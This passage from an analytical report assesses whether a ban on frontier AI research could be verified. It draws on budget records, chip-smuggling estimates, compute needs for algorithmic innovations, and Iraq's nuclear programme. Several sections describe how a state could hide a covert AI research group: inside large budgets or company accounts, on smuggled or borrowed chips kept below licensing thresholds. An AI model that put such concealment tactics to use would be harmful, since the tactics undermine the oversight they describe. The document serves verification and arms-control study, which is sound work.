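| Military budget | A total, with no detailed breakdown since 2017 | Detailed descriptions, with some classified entries |
| Intelligence budget | Nothing | Two yearly totals |
| Military contracts | Thousands of notices, often for small sums and with vague titles | Daily announcements of large contracts, and a searchable database that shows military contracts after 90 days |
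| Security requirements in job notices | Political checks, common in state jobs | Often a named level of clearance |

Chinese records are surprisingly good on small contracts, and a foreigner can learn from them that a particular university sold a particular kind of software, but they are poor on overall spending. It is easier to see how the United States government divides up its money, and Congress, auditors and a free press make large changes harder to hide. But much frontier research takes place in private companies that publish little, and government records do not cover what those companies spend of their own money. An analyst who compared only the two governments' records might conclude that China had the larger military AI effort because more of its small contracts were visible.

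### What happened when China learned that foreigners were reading

China has restricted several sources that foreign analysts relied on. Some of these restrictions are well documented, while the evidence for others comes from press reports.

The best-documented case concerns CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work. In March 2023 it told foreign universities that from 1 April they would lose access to some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. CNKI cited Chinese rules on sending data across borders, and libraries abroad passed the notice on to their readers. Foreign subscribers could still read most of its journals.

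The limits on procurement records are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2023 that Chinese data providers had restricted foreign access to records including company registrations, patents and procurement documents. The next month it reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that American think-tank studies based on such material had alarmed Chinese officials and helped prompt the restrictions. The Chinese government did not confirm this motive, but it is plausible because the studies explained exactly how foreigners were using the records, and CSET had put the raw data for its 2021 study online.

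The reported restrictions did not close off procurement records completely, since CSET still collected its 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts missing from its collection date from January to April 2023, about when the restrictions reportedly began, but CSET does not link the gap to the restrictions.

China had already hidden its lists of foreign-based recruits. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered money and posts to scientists who would move to China or work there part-time, and Chinese institutions used to publicise their recruits. In 2018 American investigators began looking into researchers who had not disclosed their ties to the plan. A US Senate investigation documented in 2019 that references to it had then disappeared from Chinese websites. In 2023 Reuters reported that a successor programme, Qiming, did not publish the names of the people it supported.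 McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing also now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for military ends, less often in public, though the policy's aims have not changed.

None of these withdrawals is strong evidence of a covert Chinese AI project. They affected whole categories of information, from census tables to company records, and American sanctions and investigations gave officials a reason to restrict access even if they had nothing specific to hide. As with papers and models, a withdrawal by one institute alone would be stronger evidence.

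The withdrawals, however, weaken other evidence. An analyst who wants to know whether an institute's purchases have jumped needs several years of earlier records, ideally saved before access ended. The remaining records may also be a biased sample, since officials who know that foreigners are reading can remove all but the harmless notices, and could even plant false ones. A verification body would do better to require certain records under the agreement than to depend on what each state publishes.

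### Whether a small programme would show in the accounts

A covert research group with 200 specialists and 4,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $140 million a year, or roughly one billion yuan. This is an illustrative estimate, not the cost of any known programme. It includes $60 million for staff, at $300,000 each in pay and overheads, and about $70 million to rent the chips around the clock at $2 an hour each. Premises and security add $10 million. Star researchers at American companies earn many times more than $300,000, while most Chinese engineers cost less. At the same rates, staff and chips for a group of 50 people with 500 chips would cost only about $24 million a year.

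For comparison, Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. In 2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that China's public and private capital spending on AI would total $84 billion to $98 billion that year.

| Total in which the programme might hide | Size | Share taken by $140 million |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's estimate of the PLA's yearly AI spending, 2020 | $1.6 billion | 9% |
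| Private AI investment in China, 2024 | $9.3 billion | 1.5% |
| The PLA's equipment budget, as CSET estimated it | $86 billion | 0.16% |
| Forecast of Chinese AI capital spending, 2025 | $84–98 billion | about 0.15% |
| American intelligence spending, 2024 | $106 billion | 0.13% |
| Private AI investment in the United States, 2024 | $109 billion | 0.13% |

Most of these totals are estimates, and their uncertainty is far larger than a $140 million programme. Even the official figures would not reveal one, because the American government publishes its intelligence totals to the nearest $100 million, and the programme is barely larger than that rounding. Spending on the National Intelligence Program also rose by $4.8 billion between 2023 and 2024, enough to fund more than thirty programmes of that size.

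The money would be easier to notice in a small organisation's accounts. An institute with a yearly budget of $20 million could not spend another $140 million without its suppliers, auditors and rivals asking questions. A state aware of this would choose a large company, where the same sum might pass as a slightly higher computing bill. It might not even need public money, since a company could pay for the work itself, as High-Flyer did for DeepSeek's early research. DeepSeek's computing probably cost more than three times what the imaginary programme would cost in a year.

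Inspectors with a right to see a company's internal accounts could do better than outsiders, because they could ask what each team had spent and on what. They would still have to recognise forbidden work under an innocent project name. But half of the estimated cost is for chips, and inspectors could compare the accounts with data centre logs of who used the chips and for how long.

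## Smuggled AI chips and the hardware that research needs

Chips would account for half the cost of the 200-person group imagined above, and in some ways they are easier to trace than money. A few companies design nearly all the advanced ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. American officials, journalists and researchers have since tried to count the chips that reached China anyway. Their efforts are a useful test of what chip purchases could reveal under a research ban, because smugglers, like people running a covert project, have money, foreign partners and a strong reason to hide.

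### How Epoch AI counted smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. It puts the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

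A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supplier and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers made one estimate from the supplier end and one from the buyer end. For the supplier end, they listed twelve cases alleged in indictments or the press, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that capacity.

The larger case concerns the American server maker Super Micro, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors accused three people linked to the company of arranging for a South-East Asian firm to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China, according to the indictment described in Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported that by December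 2026 one defendant had pleaded guilty, another had pleaded not guilty and the third was still at large.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The company says it complies with export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

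Epoch AI then adjusted for errors in these cases and for diverted chips that had not been found. Its researchers assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro order reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. They reduced the total by about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports. They also guessed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diverted chips, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

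A rough version of the sum takes the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Super Micro capacity, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The institute's simulation, which drew each uncertain value at random many times, gave a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough sum reproduces nearly all of that range. If investigators found 80% of the chips, the total is 190,000, and if they found 10%, it is about 1.5 million. Nobody has measured this rate, and the report gives inconsistent ranges for it, 10% to 80% in the text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

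Epoch AI relied on reporters who had contacted dealers for its estimate of the Chinese end of the route. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers by plausible yearly sales, mostly between about 200 and 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. The method builds on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

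The final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the estimates have unrelated errors. These two draw on some of the same reporting, and five of the twelve cases appear in the evidence for both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

### Why the documented cases give a lower figure

The documented cases come to less than half of the median mainly because Epoch AI assumes that most smuggling stays hidden. Cases do seem to surface late. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a Californian businessman whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China, including through sales to the Chinese government. His company had received $176 million from two Malaysia-based shippers in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million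 in AI hardware to China* (2026), but it was not on Epoch AI's list in April.

Trade statistics also suggest unrecorded shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the missing servers may belong to cases already known, so adding the gap to the documented total could count them twice.

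The documented total could also be too high. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But the guilty plea in the Super Micro case is hard to square with the 2025 claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted by CyberScoop, that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### The hardware behind 36 innovations

Smuggling on this scale matters for a research ban only if researchers need many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigates how many they have used. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

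For each innovation, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of calculations in the published experiments and the hardware capacity, which is the number of calculations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. He found the total by adding up the calculations used to train every model. The two quantities can differ widely, because a small machine can do a very large number of calculations if it runs for long enough.

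The table converts some of his totals into running time on eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The assumed speed is 330 trillion calculations a second per chip, the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3. Small experiments often use chips less efficiently, so these times are only a guide.

| Innovation | Purpose | Calculations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
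| Transformer, 2017 | Model structure | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Faster use of a chip's memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Grouped-query attention, 2023 | Less memory when the model runs | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Less memory when the model runs | 1.6 × 10²³ | almost 2 years |
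| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Training to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.6 years |

Barnett concluded that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations on eight H100s or fewer. They could also have developed about half using no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He therefore expects that limits on computing power alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

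The "half" is imprecise because his appendix gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 14 used no more than the capacity of eight H100s, which is 61% of the innovations with a figure but 39% of the whole catalogue. The 13 without a figure include several of the most compute-intensive, such as multi-token prediction and multi-head latent attention.

Some innovations needed many chips but very little calculation. For example, methods for dividing a training run among thousands of chips leave the mathematics unchanged, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. But one such method used capacity equal to about 480 H100s, and a team could not have tested it properly on eight, however long it ran the test.

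Barnett's catalogue covers only published successes, and leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that the researchers built on, and methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret. Each innovation therefore took more computing than his figures show. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. A team with fewer chips could have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

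### Eight chips among 660,000

If half of such innovations need only eight H100s, the amount of hardware already smuggled into China is enormous by comparison:

660,000 ÷ 8 = 82,500

The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would equip 82,500 groups with eight H100-equivalents each, and the low end of its range would equip about 36,000. Scher estimated that the world has tens of thousands of frontier researchers, so a state would run out of suitable people long before it ran out of chips. The number of groups that could be equipped is therefore not a forecast of the number of secret laboratories.

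The hardware a single group needs is also cheap. One order in the Californian indictment was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. Smuggled chips were more expensive in one reported order, where 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer cost $120 million, or $400,000 for the eight in a server. Many university departments could afford either price, and an analyst monitoring total sales would never notice the purchase. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

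Purchase records sometimes reveal small orders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, enough for seven groups of eight. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the analysts could count only those named in the documents. They also relied on buyers publishing their purchases, which a covert project would avoid.

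Large orders are harder to hide because more people handle them. According to Barnett's comparison, developers trained the leading models of 2025 on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. That much hardware would cost between $350 million and $5 billion at the prices above, and the manufacturer, the bank or the data centre's owner might ask questions about an order that size. The $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff.

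The customer for that order was a Chinese electrical appliance company, and smuggled chips often have commercial buyers. Owning advanced chips also doesn't prove smuggling, because the US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A purchase of 10,000 chips therefore indicates that somebody is planning a large computing effort, but not whether it includes forbidden research. The purchase of one server has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for both a large computing effort and forbidden research, because nearly every sizeable country has innocent buyers of such machines.

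Rules aimed at large users do not reach small groups either. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says this equals about 750 H100s. Eight rented H100s would be about 1% of the threshold.

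### When small experiments mislead

A method that works on eight chips may fail on 10,000, and its inventors may have no way to know. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded from a series of experiments that developers should use most of any increase in computing power for larger models and relatively little for more text. Two years later Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and text in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models. The two approaches perform about equally well in the range he tested and differ only in larger models. The experiments that identified the better approach would occupy eight H100s for 15 months.

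Companies also use a lot of computing power to check other people's ideas. OpenAI researchers used about 6.6 × 10²² calculations in their published work on training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text. DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² on its own tests before adopting the method. A small hidden group could read the published work but would lack the computing power for tests like DeepSeek's.

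A further difficulty is that some innovations bring most of their benefit only at scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, they removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested this way made training less than ten times more efficient.

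Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of language model that transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage kept growing with scale, and when they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers gave an efficiency gain of about 350 times. Together, this switch and the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because such gains multiply.

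If most future innovations behave like this, a team confined to small experiments would struggle to recognise the best ideas, and might discard some that look useless at first. But the largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the factor of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out newer training methods for reasoning models.

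Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have produced methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that help small models instead. Barnett also thinks this shift is plausible.

The transformer complicates the argument for scale, because its inventors used a single machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s, yet it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Gundlach's team also tested small models of several sizes and detected the transformer's growing advantage from the trend. A hidden group could do the same, but it would risk repeating Kaplan's mistake. Dependence on scale therefore seems to limit a small group's ability to confirm and exploit ideas more than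 its ability to invent them.

### How far a group could get before it needed visible hardware

Barnett found that the hardware capacity researchers used to develop new methods has also grown, roughly doubling each year. Among innovations that took significant calculation, the total number of calculations grew about two and a half times a year. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and one that took significant calculation would typically need 10²⁴ calculations. At the rate used in the table, eight H100s would take 12 years to do that many and 1,000 would take five weeks.

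A careful team might manage with less, but a group with one server would probably still fall further behind the research that companies were doing before a ban. It could invent new model architectures, improve the code that runs on each chip, and test ideas on small models, but it could not reliably tell which ideas would work in a frontier model or test methods for coordinating thousands of chips.

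To find out, the group would probably need several hundred to 1,000 chips for a few weeks at a time. Buying 1,000 H100s would cost $35 million to $50 million, and running them would take more than a megawatt of power. An order of that size might attract attention, but a state could avoid a new purchase by lending the group 1,000 chips from a data centre it already owned. Those chips would be 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled hardware, and analysts would not notice so small a number when they cannot say whether the total is 290,000 or 1.6 million.

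Using the results to train a secret frontier model would take ten to a hundred times as many chips as the research. A state with no chips would have to buy on the scale of the Super Micro case, which investigators eventually uncovered, but a state with a large hidden stock might not have to buy any. One modelled covert project uses 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than the median estimate of what smugglers had already delivered. Even if a large purchase exposed the project, it might come years after the forbidden research had begun.

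## Iraq's nuclear programme, missed in the 1980s and imagined in 2002

Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders made both possible errors about one country. In the 1980s it bought equipment across Europe for a secret nuclear weapons programme, and foreign governments and inspectors missed most of it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, largely from another set of purchases, that Iraq had restarted the programme. Investigators later searched Iraq's sites and files and questioned its scientists, so researchers can compare what analysts believed with what Iraq was doing.

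### A secret programme beside inspected reactors

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapon designers usually want about 90% uranium-235, and raising its share is called enrichment. Iraq concentrated on enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, cutting off its route to plutonium, the other bomb material.

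Its most advanced method was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a semicircle. Heavier atoms swing wider, so the two kinds land in different places. The radius of the path grows with the square root of the mass:

√(238/235) ≈ 1.0064

The radius in Iraq's larger machines was about 1.2 metres, so the two kinds of atom landed only about 15 millimetres apart. Each machine processed very little uranium, so Iraq planned dozens of them, with huge magnets and a large electricity supply. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Technical descriptions were in public libraries, but few analysts expected anyone to revive the method.

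According to common later estimates, the programme employed about 7,000 scientific and technical staff and cost up to $10 billion. Its staff was about 35 times as large as that of the hypothetical AI group whose budget would be hard to find.

Iraq relied heavily on foreign suppliers and training. German engineers sold it designs for centrifuges, an alternative to magnetic enrichment. Matrix Churchill, a British machine-tool maker that Iraqi investors had bought in 1987, supplied precision machinery. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the magnetic work, had studied in Britain and worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 1989 Iraqi specialists attended an international symposium on detonation in Portland, Oregon.

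Outsiders noticed some of this. In March 1990 customs officers at Heathrow airport intercepted American-made capacitors bound for Iraq that were suitable for nuclear detonators. But Iraq had spent most of the decade at war with Iran, and a country that makes its own shells and missiles also buys machine tools and sends engineers to conferences on explosives, so those activities alone did not show that it had a nuclear weapons programme.

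Throughout this period, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings of the same complex, which the inspectors did not routinely enter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

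Intelligence agencies did only a little better. In September 1990 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. It thought that without significant foreign help, Iraq would need at least four years to make enough material for one bomb. A year later, after inspectors had examined the programme, the JIC judged that Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993 if the Gulf War had not happened.

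These assessments appear in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review. The review describes the 1993 date as at least two years earlier than the pre-war estimate, but it compares the date for a first weapon with the JIC's earlier date for a small stockpile. For a first weapon, the difference was closer to one year.

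American agencies were further from the truth. In November 1990 they expected Iraq to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Robb, Silberman and colleagues' *Case Study* (2005), from a presidential commission on intelligence about Iraq, describes how surprised the agencies were by what they later learned.

### What exposed the programme

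Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme, because the ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider access. The coalition's target list included two nuclear sites when the air war began that January, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

The inspectors needed help to find the magnets, and it came from an Iraqi engineer who had defected to American forces and described the enrichment machines. In late June inspectors photographed large magnet parts on lorries leaving a military site near Falluja, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium. In September another team found a large collection of documents, which the JIC took as confirmation of a comprehensive weapons programme.

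Iraq hid one part of its nuclear programme for four more years, disclosing it only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected. In August 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a single bomb within a year, using reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The JIC had considered this possibility at the time and judged the technical problems "virtually insurmountable". Iraqi officials said they had given up the plan because the IAEA would have noticed. The JIC added that Iraq had also lacked enough material.

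### The aluminium tubes

A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands together.

From the late 1990s, British intelligence had reports that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium, which international sanctions prohibited. In June 2001, part of a Chinese-made shipment was stopped in Jordan. Iraq then tried more suppliers and middlemen around the world, and by November it wanted 100,000 tubes.

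The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) quickly linked the tubes to centrifuges. A document of 14 June 2001, quoted in Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that they matched none of his designs. The tubes' walls were more than three millimetres thick, roughly three times as thick as those of Zippe's rotors. To use the tubes in a centrifuge, Iraq would have had to shorten them and shave metal off the inside and outside.

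A simpler explanation was that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq's army fired an 81-millimetre rocket, apparently based on an Italian model, whose casing was a tube of the same size and metal. Iraq had declared well over 50,000 such tubes to inspectors in 1996. British intelligence reports mentioned the rocket explanation as early as summer 2001, and one of the earliest reports recorded that Iraq had sought identical tubes from Switzerland, "probably for the Iraqi Air Force".

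| Evidence | If the tubes were for rockets | If they were for centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Same size and metal as the declared rocket tubes | Expected | A coincidence or a deliberate disguise |
| Too long and thick for a rotor | No difficulty | Substantial machining needed |
| Very fine tolerances | Copied from imported rockets | Useful, but machining would remove the precise surfaces |
| Up to 100,000 wanted | Close to the number Iraq used in 1989–96 | Many times what a first plant would need |
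| No rotor drawings, bearings or end caps found after the invasion | Expected | Hard to explain |

Some details of the rocket explanation were odd. Rocket experts told Butler's committee that steel would have been more suitable and that rockets did not need such fine tolerances. The IAEA found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, which explains much of the needless precision. At least one American rocket used the same aluminium.

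In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies nevertheless agreed in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They cited its pursuit of the aluminium tubes as "compelling evidence". The Department of Energy, which has the government's centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for rockets. Administration officials played down this dissent in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Albright (2003) recalls in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* that President Bush and his senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge components.

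British analysts were more careful, and in March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee reported that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme. The government's public dossier that September repeated this caution but left out that the tubes would need machining before they could be used in centrifuges. Butler's committee concluded that the omission made the nuclear explanation look materially stronger than it was.

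### What the inquiries found

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report (PBS NewsHour, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004), which concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, not a nuclear programme. This criticism is more serious than one based only on hindsight, because analysts already had the facts they needed.

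The senators also blamed "group think" for a widespread presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, according to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. They found that in some cases analysts had based new judgements on earlier ones without repeating the doubts attached to them.

According to Robb, Silberman and colleagues, analysts reasoned that the tubes could be used in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding nuclear work. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They therefore treated evidence for the rocket explanation as evidence of deception, and almost no fact could have proved the nuclear theory wrong. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

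Butler's committee was less critical of the JIC's nuclear work, which it called thorough and balanced, and thought the JIC had been right to consider whether the tubes were for centrifuges. But it concluded that the JIC had given too much weight to one claim, reported in May 2001, that Iraq had recalled its nuclear scientists in 1998. The claim came from two new informants, neither of whom had direct, current knowledge. Analysts monitoring a ban on AI research would look for similar reports of scientists being called back to secret work.

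### How the first error shaped the second

After 1991 American analysts knew they had overlooked a large programme, and Robb, Silberman and colleagues found that this humbling discovery influenced the analysts' work for years. In 1997 the analysts still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme. They believed Iraq would need five to seven years to make material for a bomb, but could not say whether it had already started. They gradually went from reasonably suspecting that Iraq would try again to presuming that it had.

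Butler's committee found the same tendency in Britain, where past underestimates had a more lasting effect on analysts than past overestimates. Before the 1991 war, for example, analysts estimated that Iraq could produce 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical warfare agent a year, and assumed two years of production at full capacity to reach a stock of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. They explained these assumptions at the time, but from May 1991 the JIC no longer stated in its papers that such figures were a worst case.

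Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the programme's history, though inspectors could not fully verify this. To anyone comparing the declaration with the old estimate, thousands of tonnes would have seemed to be missing. Inspectors asking a state to account for its former AI researchers could likewise wrongly conclude that some were missing if their estimate of the original number was too high.

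American analysts also misjudged what it meant to find nothing. In 1990 they had detected no programme and took this as a sign that Iraq was far from a bomb, although they could see little of what was happening there. By 2002 they attributed the lack of firm evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment, even though inspectors had worked there for seven years, until December 1998.

Those years of inspection should have made the lack of evidence much more reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a programme is 30% and that observers never report a programme that doesn't exist. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 26% if observers would miss a real programme 80% of the time, but to 4% if inspectors with wide access would miss it only 10% of the time.

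Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign. The invasion began thirteen days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

The tubes were one of several arguments for a war that killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops. An unnecessary inspection would have done very little harm by comparison. The evidence about the tubes was a good reason to send inspectors, who got the answer right.

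### The evidential value of a dual-use purchase

A dual-use item has both a forbidden use and a civilian or otherwise permitted one, so analysts must ask whether a secret programme could use it and how often states without such a programme buy it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a secret centrifuge programme in Iraq is 10%. Suppose also that 60% of states with such a programme and 10% of states without one try to import high-strength aluminium tubes. The likelihood ratio is 6, so Iraq's attempt to import them raises the probability to 40%.

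But Iraq made rockets from these tubes, and few states do. Suppose that, among states that make such rockets, 95% of those with a centrifuge programme and 90% of those without one import the tubes. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the probability rises only to between 10% and 11%. Once the analyst knows that the state uses the tubes for rockets, the same order is almost no evidence of a centrifuge programme, where before it was strong evidence.

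The purchases that Iraq did not appear to make were also relevant. Besides a rotor, a centrifuge needs bearings, end caps and a motor. If analysts would detect orders for these parts in half of the states with a programme and in 5% of those without one, finding no orders has a likelihood ratio of 50/95, or about 0.53, and the probability of a programme falls to about 6%.

Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets was weak evidence by itself, because a government hiding a nuclear weapons programme would have said the same. It was still useful because inspectors could check it against the rocket factory's records and the stock declared in 1996.

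AI chips are harder to assess this way. Investigators could measure an aluminium tube and compare it with a rocket and a centrifuge rotor, but permitted and forbidden AI work can run on identical chips. Investigators would also learn less from related purchases, because both kinds of work need the same cooling, networking and power.

### What the IAEA changed after 1991

The failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s persuaded governments to strengthen the inspection system. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. More than 140 states now have one in force. Baker notes that the protocol makes it politically much easier to inspect suspect undeclared sites.

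States with an additional protocol must tell the IAEA about any research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to used fuel) that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it involves no nuclear material. They must make a reasonable effort to report private research on enrichment. The protocol also covers factories that make listed equipment, such as centrifuge rotors and magnetic separators. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

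Under these rules, Iraq would have had to report its magnet research before any uranium entered a machine, or break the agreement by hiding it. A duty to declare also makes an undeclared laboratory much less likely to have an innocent explanation, because most honest states will have declared theirs. Without that duty, a state may have left a laboratory unannounced simply because nobody asked about it.

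The IAEA also began to collect public information systematically, including scientific papers, and to compare it with states' declarations. In 2004, for example, the agency noticed papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority describing experiments with nuclear material that Egypt had not reported. Egypt then admitted reporting failures, and inspectors found no sign of a weapons programme.

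The papers helped because the scientists had published their work, whereas Flerov's clue was that papers were missing. They provided evidence of undeclared experiments but almost none of an attempt to build a bomb, which the scientists would have had strong reason not to publish.

Trade data also became more important. Under the protocol, states report exports of listed nuclear equipment. After the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed in 2004, the IAEA also began asking companies to share suspicious enquiries. A supplier may remember who placed an order it refused, even though the order left no shipping record.

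### A test of trade records

*Signals in the Noise*, by the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports a two-year trial of what public trade data can reveal. The Initiative and C4ADS, which later searched Chinese records for restricted chips, mapped who traded with whom and used machine learning to flag companies that might be dealing in nuclear goods illegally.

In a set of more than four million records, the software found 50 new leads for people to examine. Automating data preparation saved hundreds of hours, and the method identified up to twice as many potentially risky organisations as earlier manual work. During the trial, the US government added at least ten of the organisations the project had identified to an export control list.

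The listings are encouraging because officials outside the project also considered these companies a risk. However, the listings do not show how many of the other leads were innocent or how many smugglers the software missed. A company's presence on a control list also does not prove that it supplied a weapons programme.

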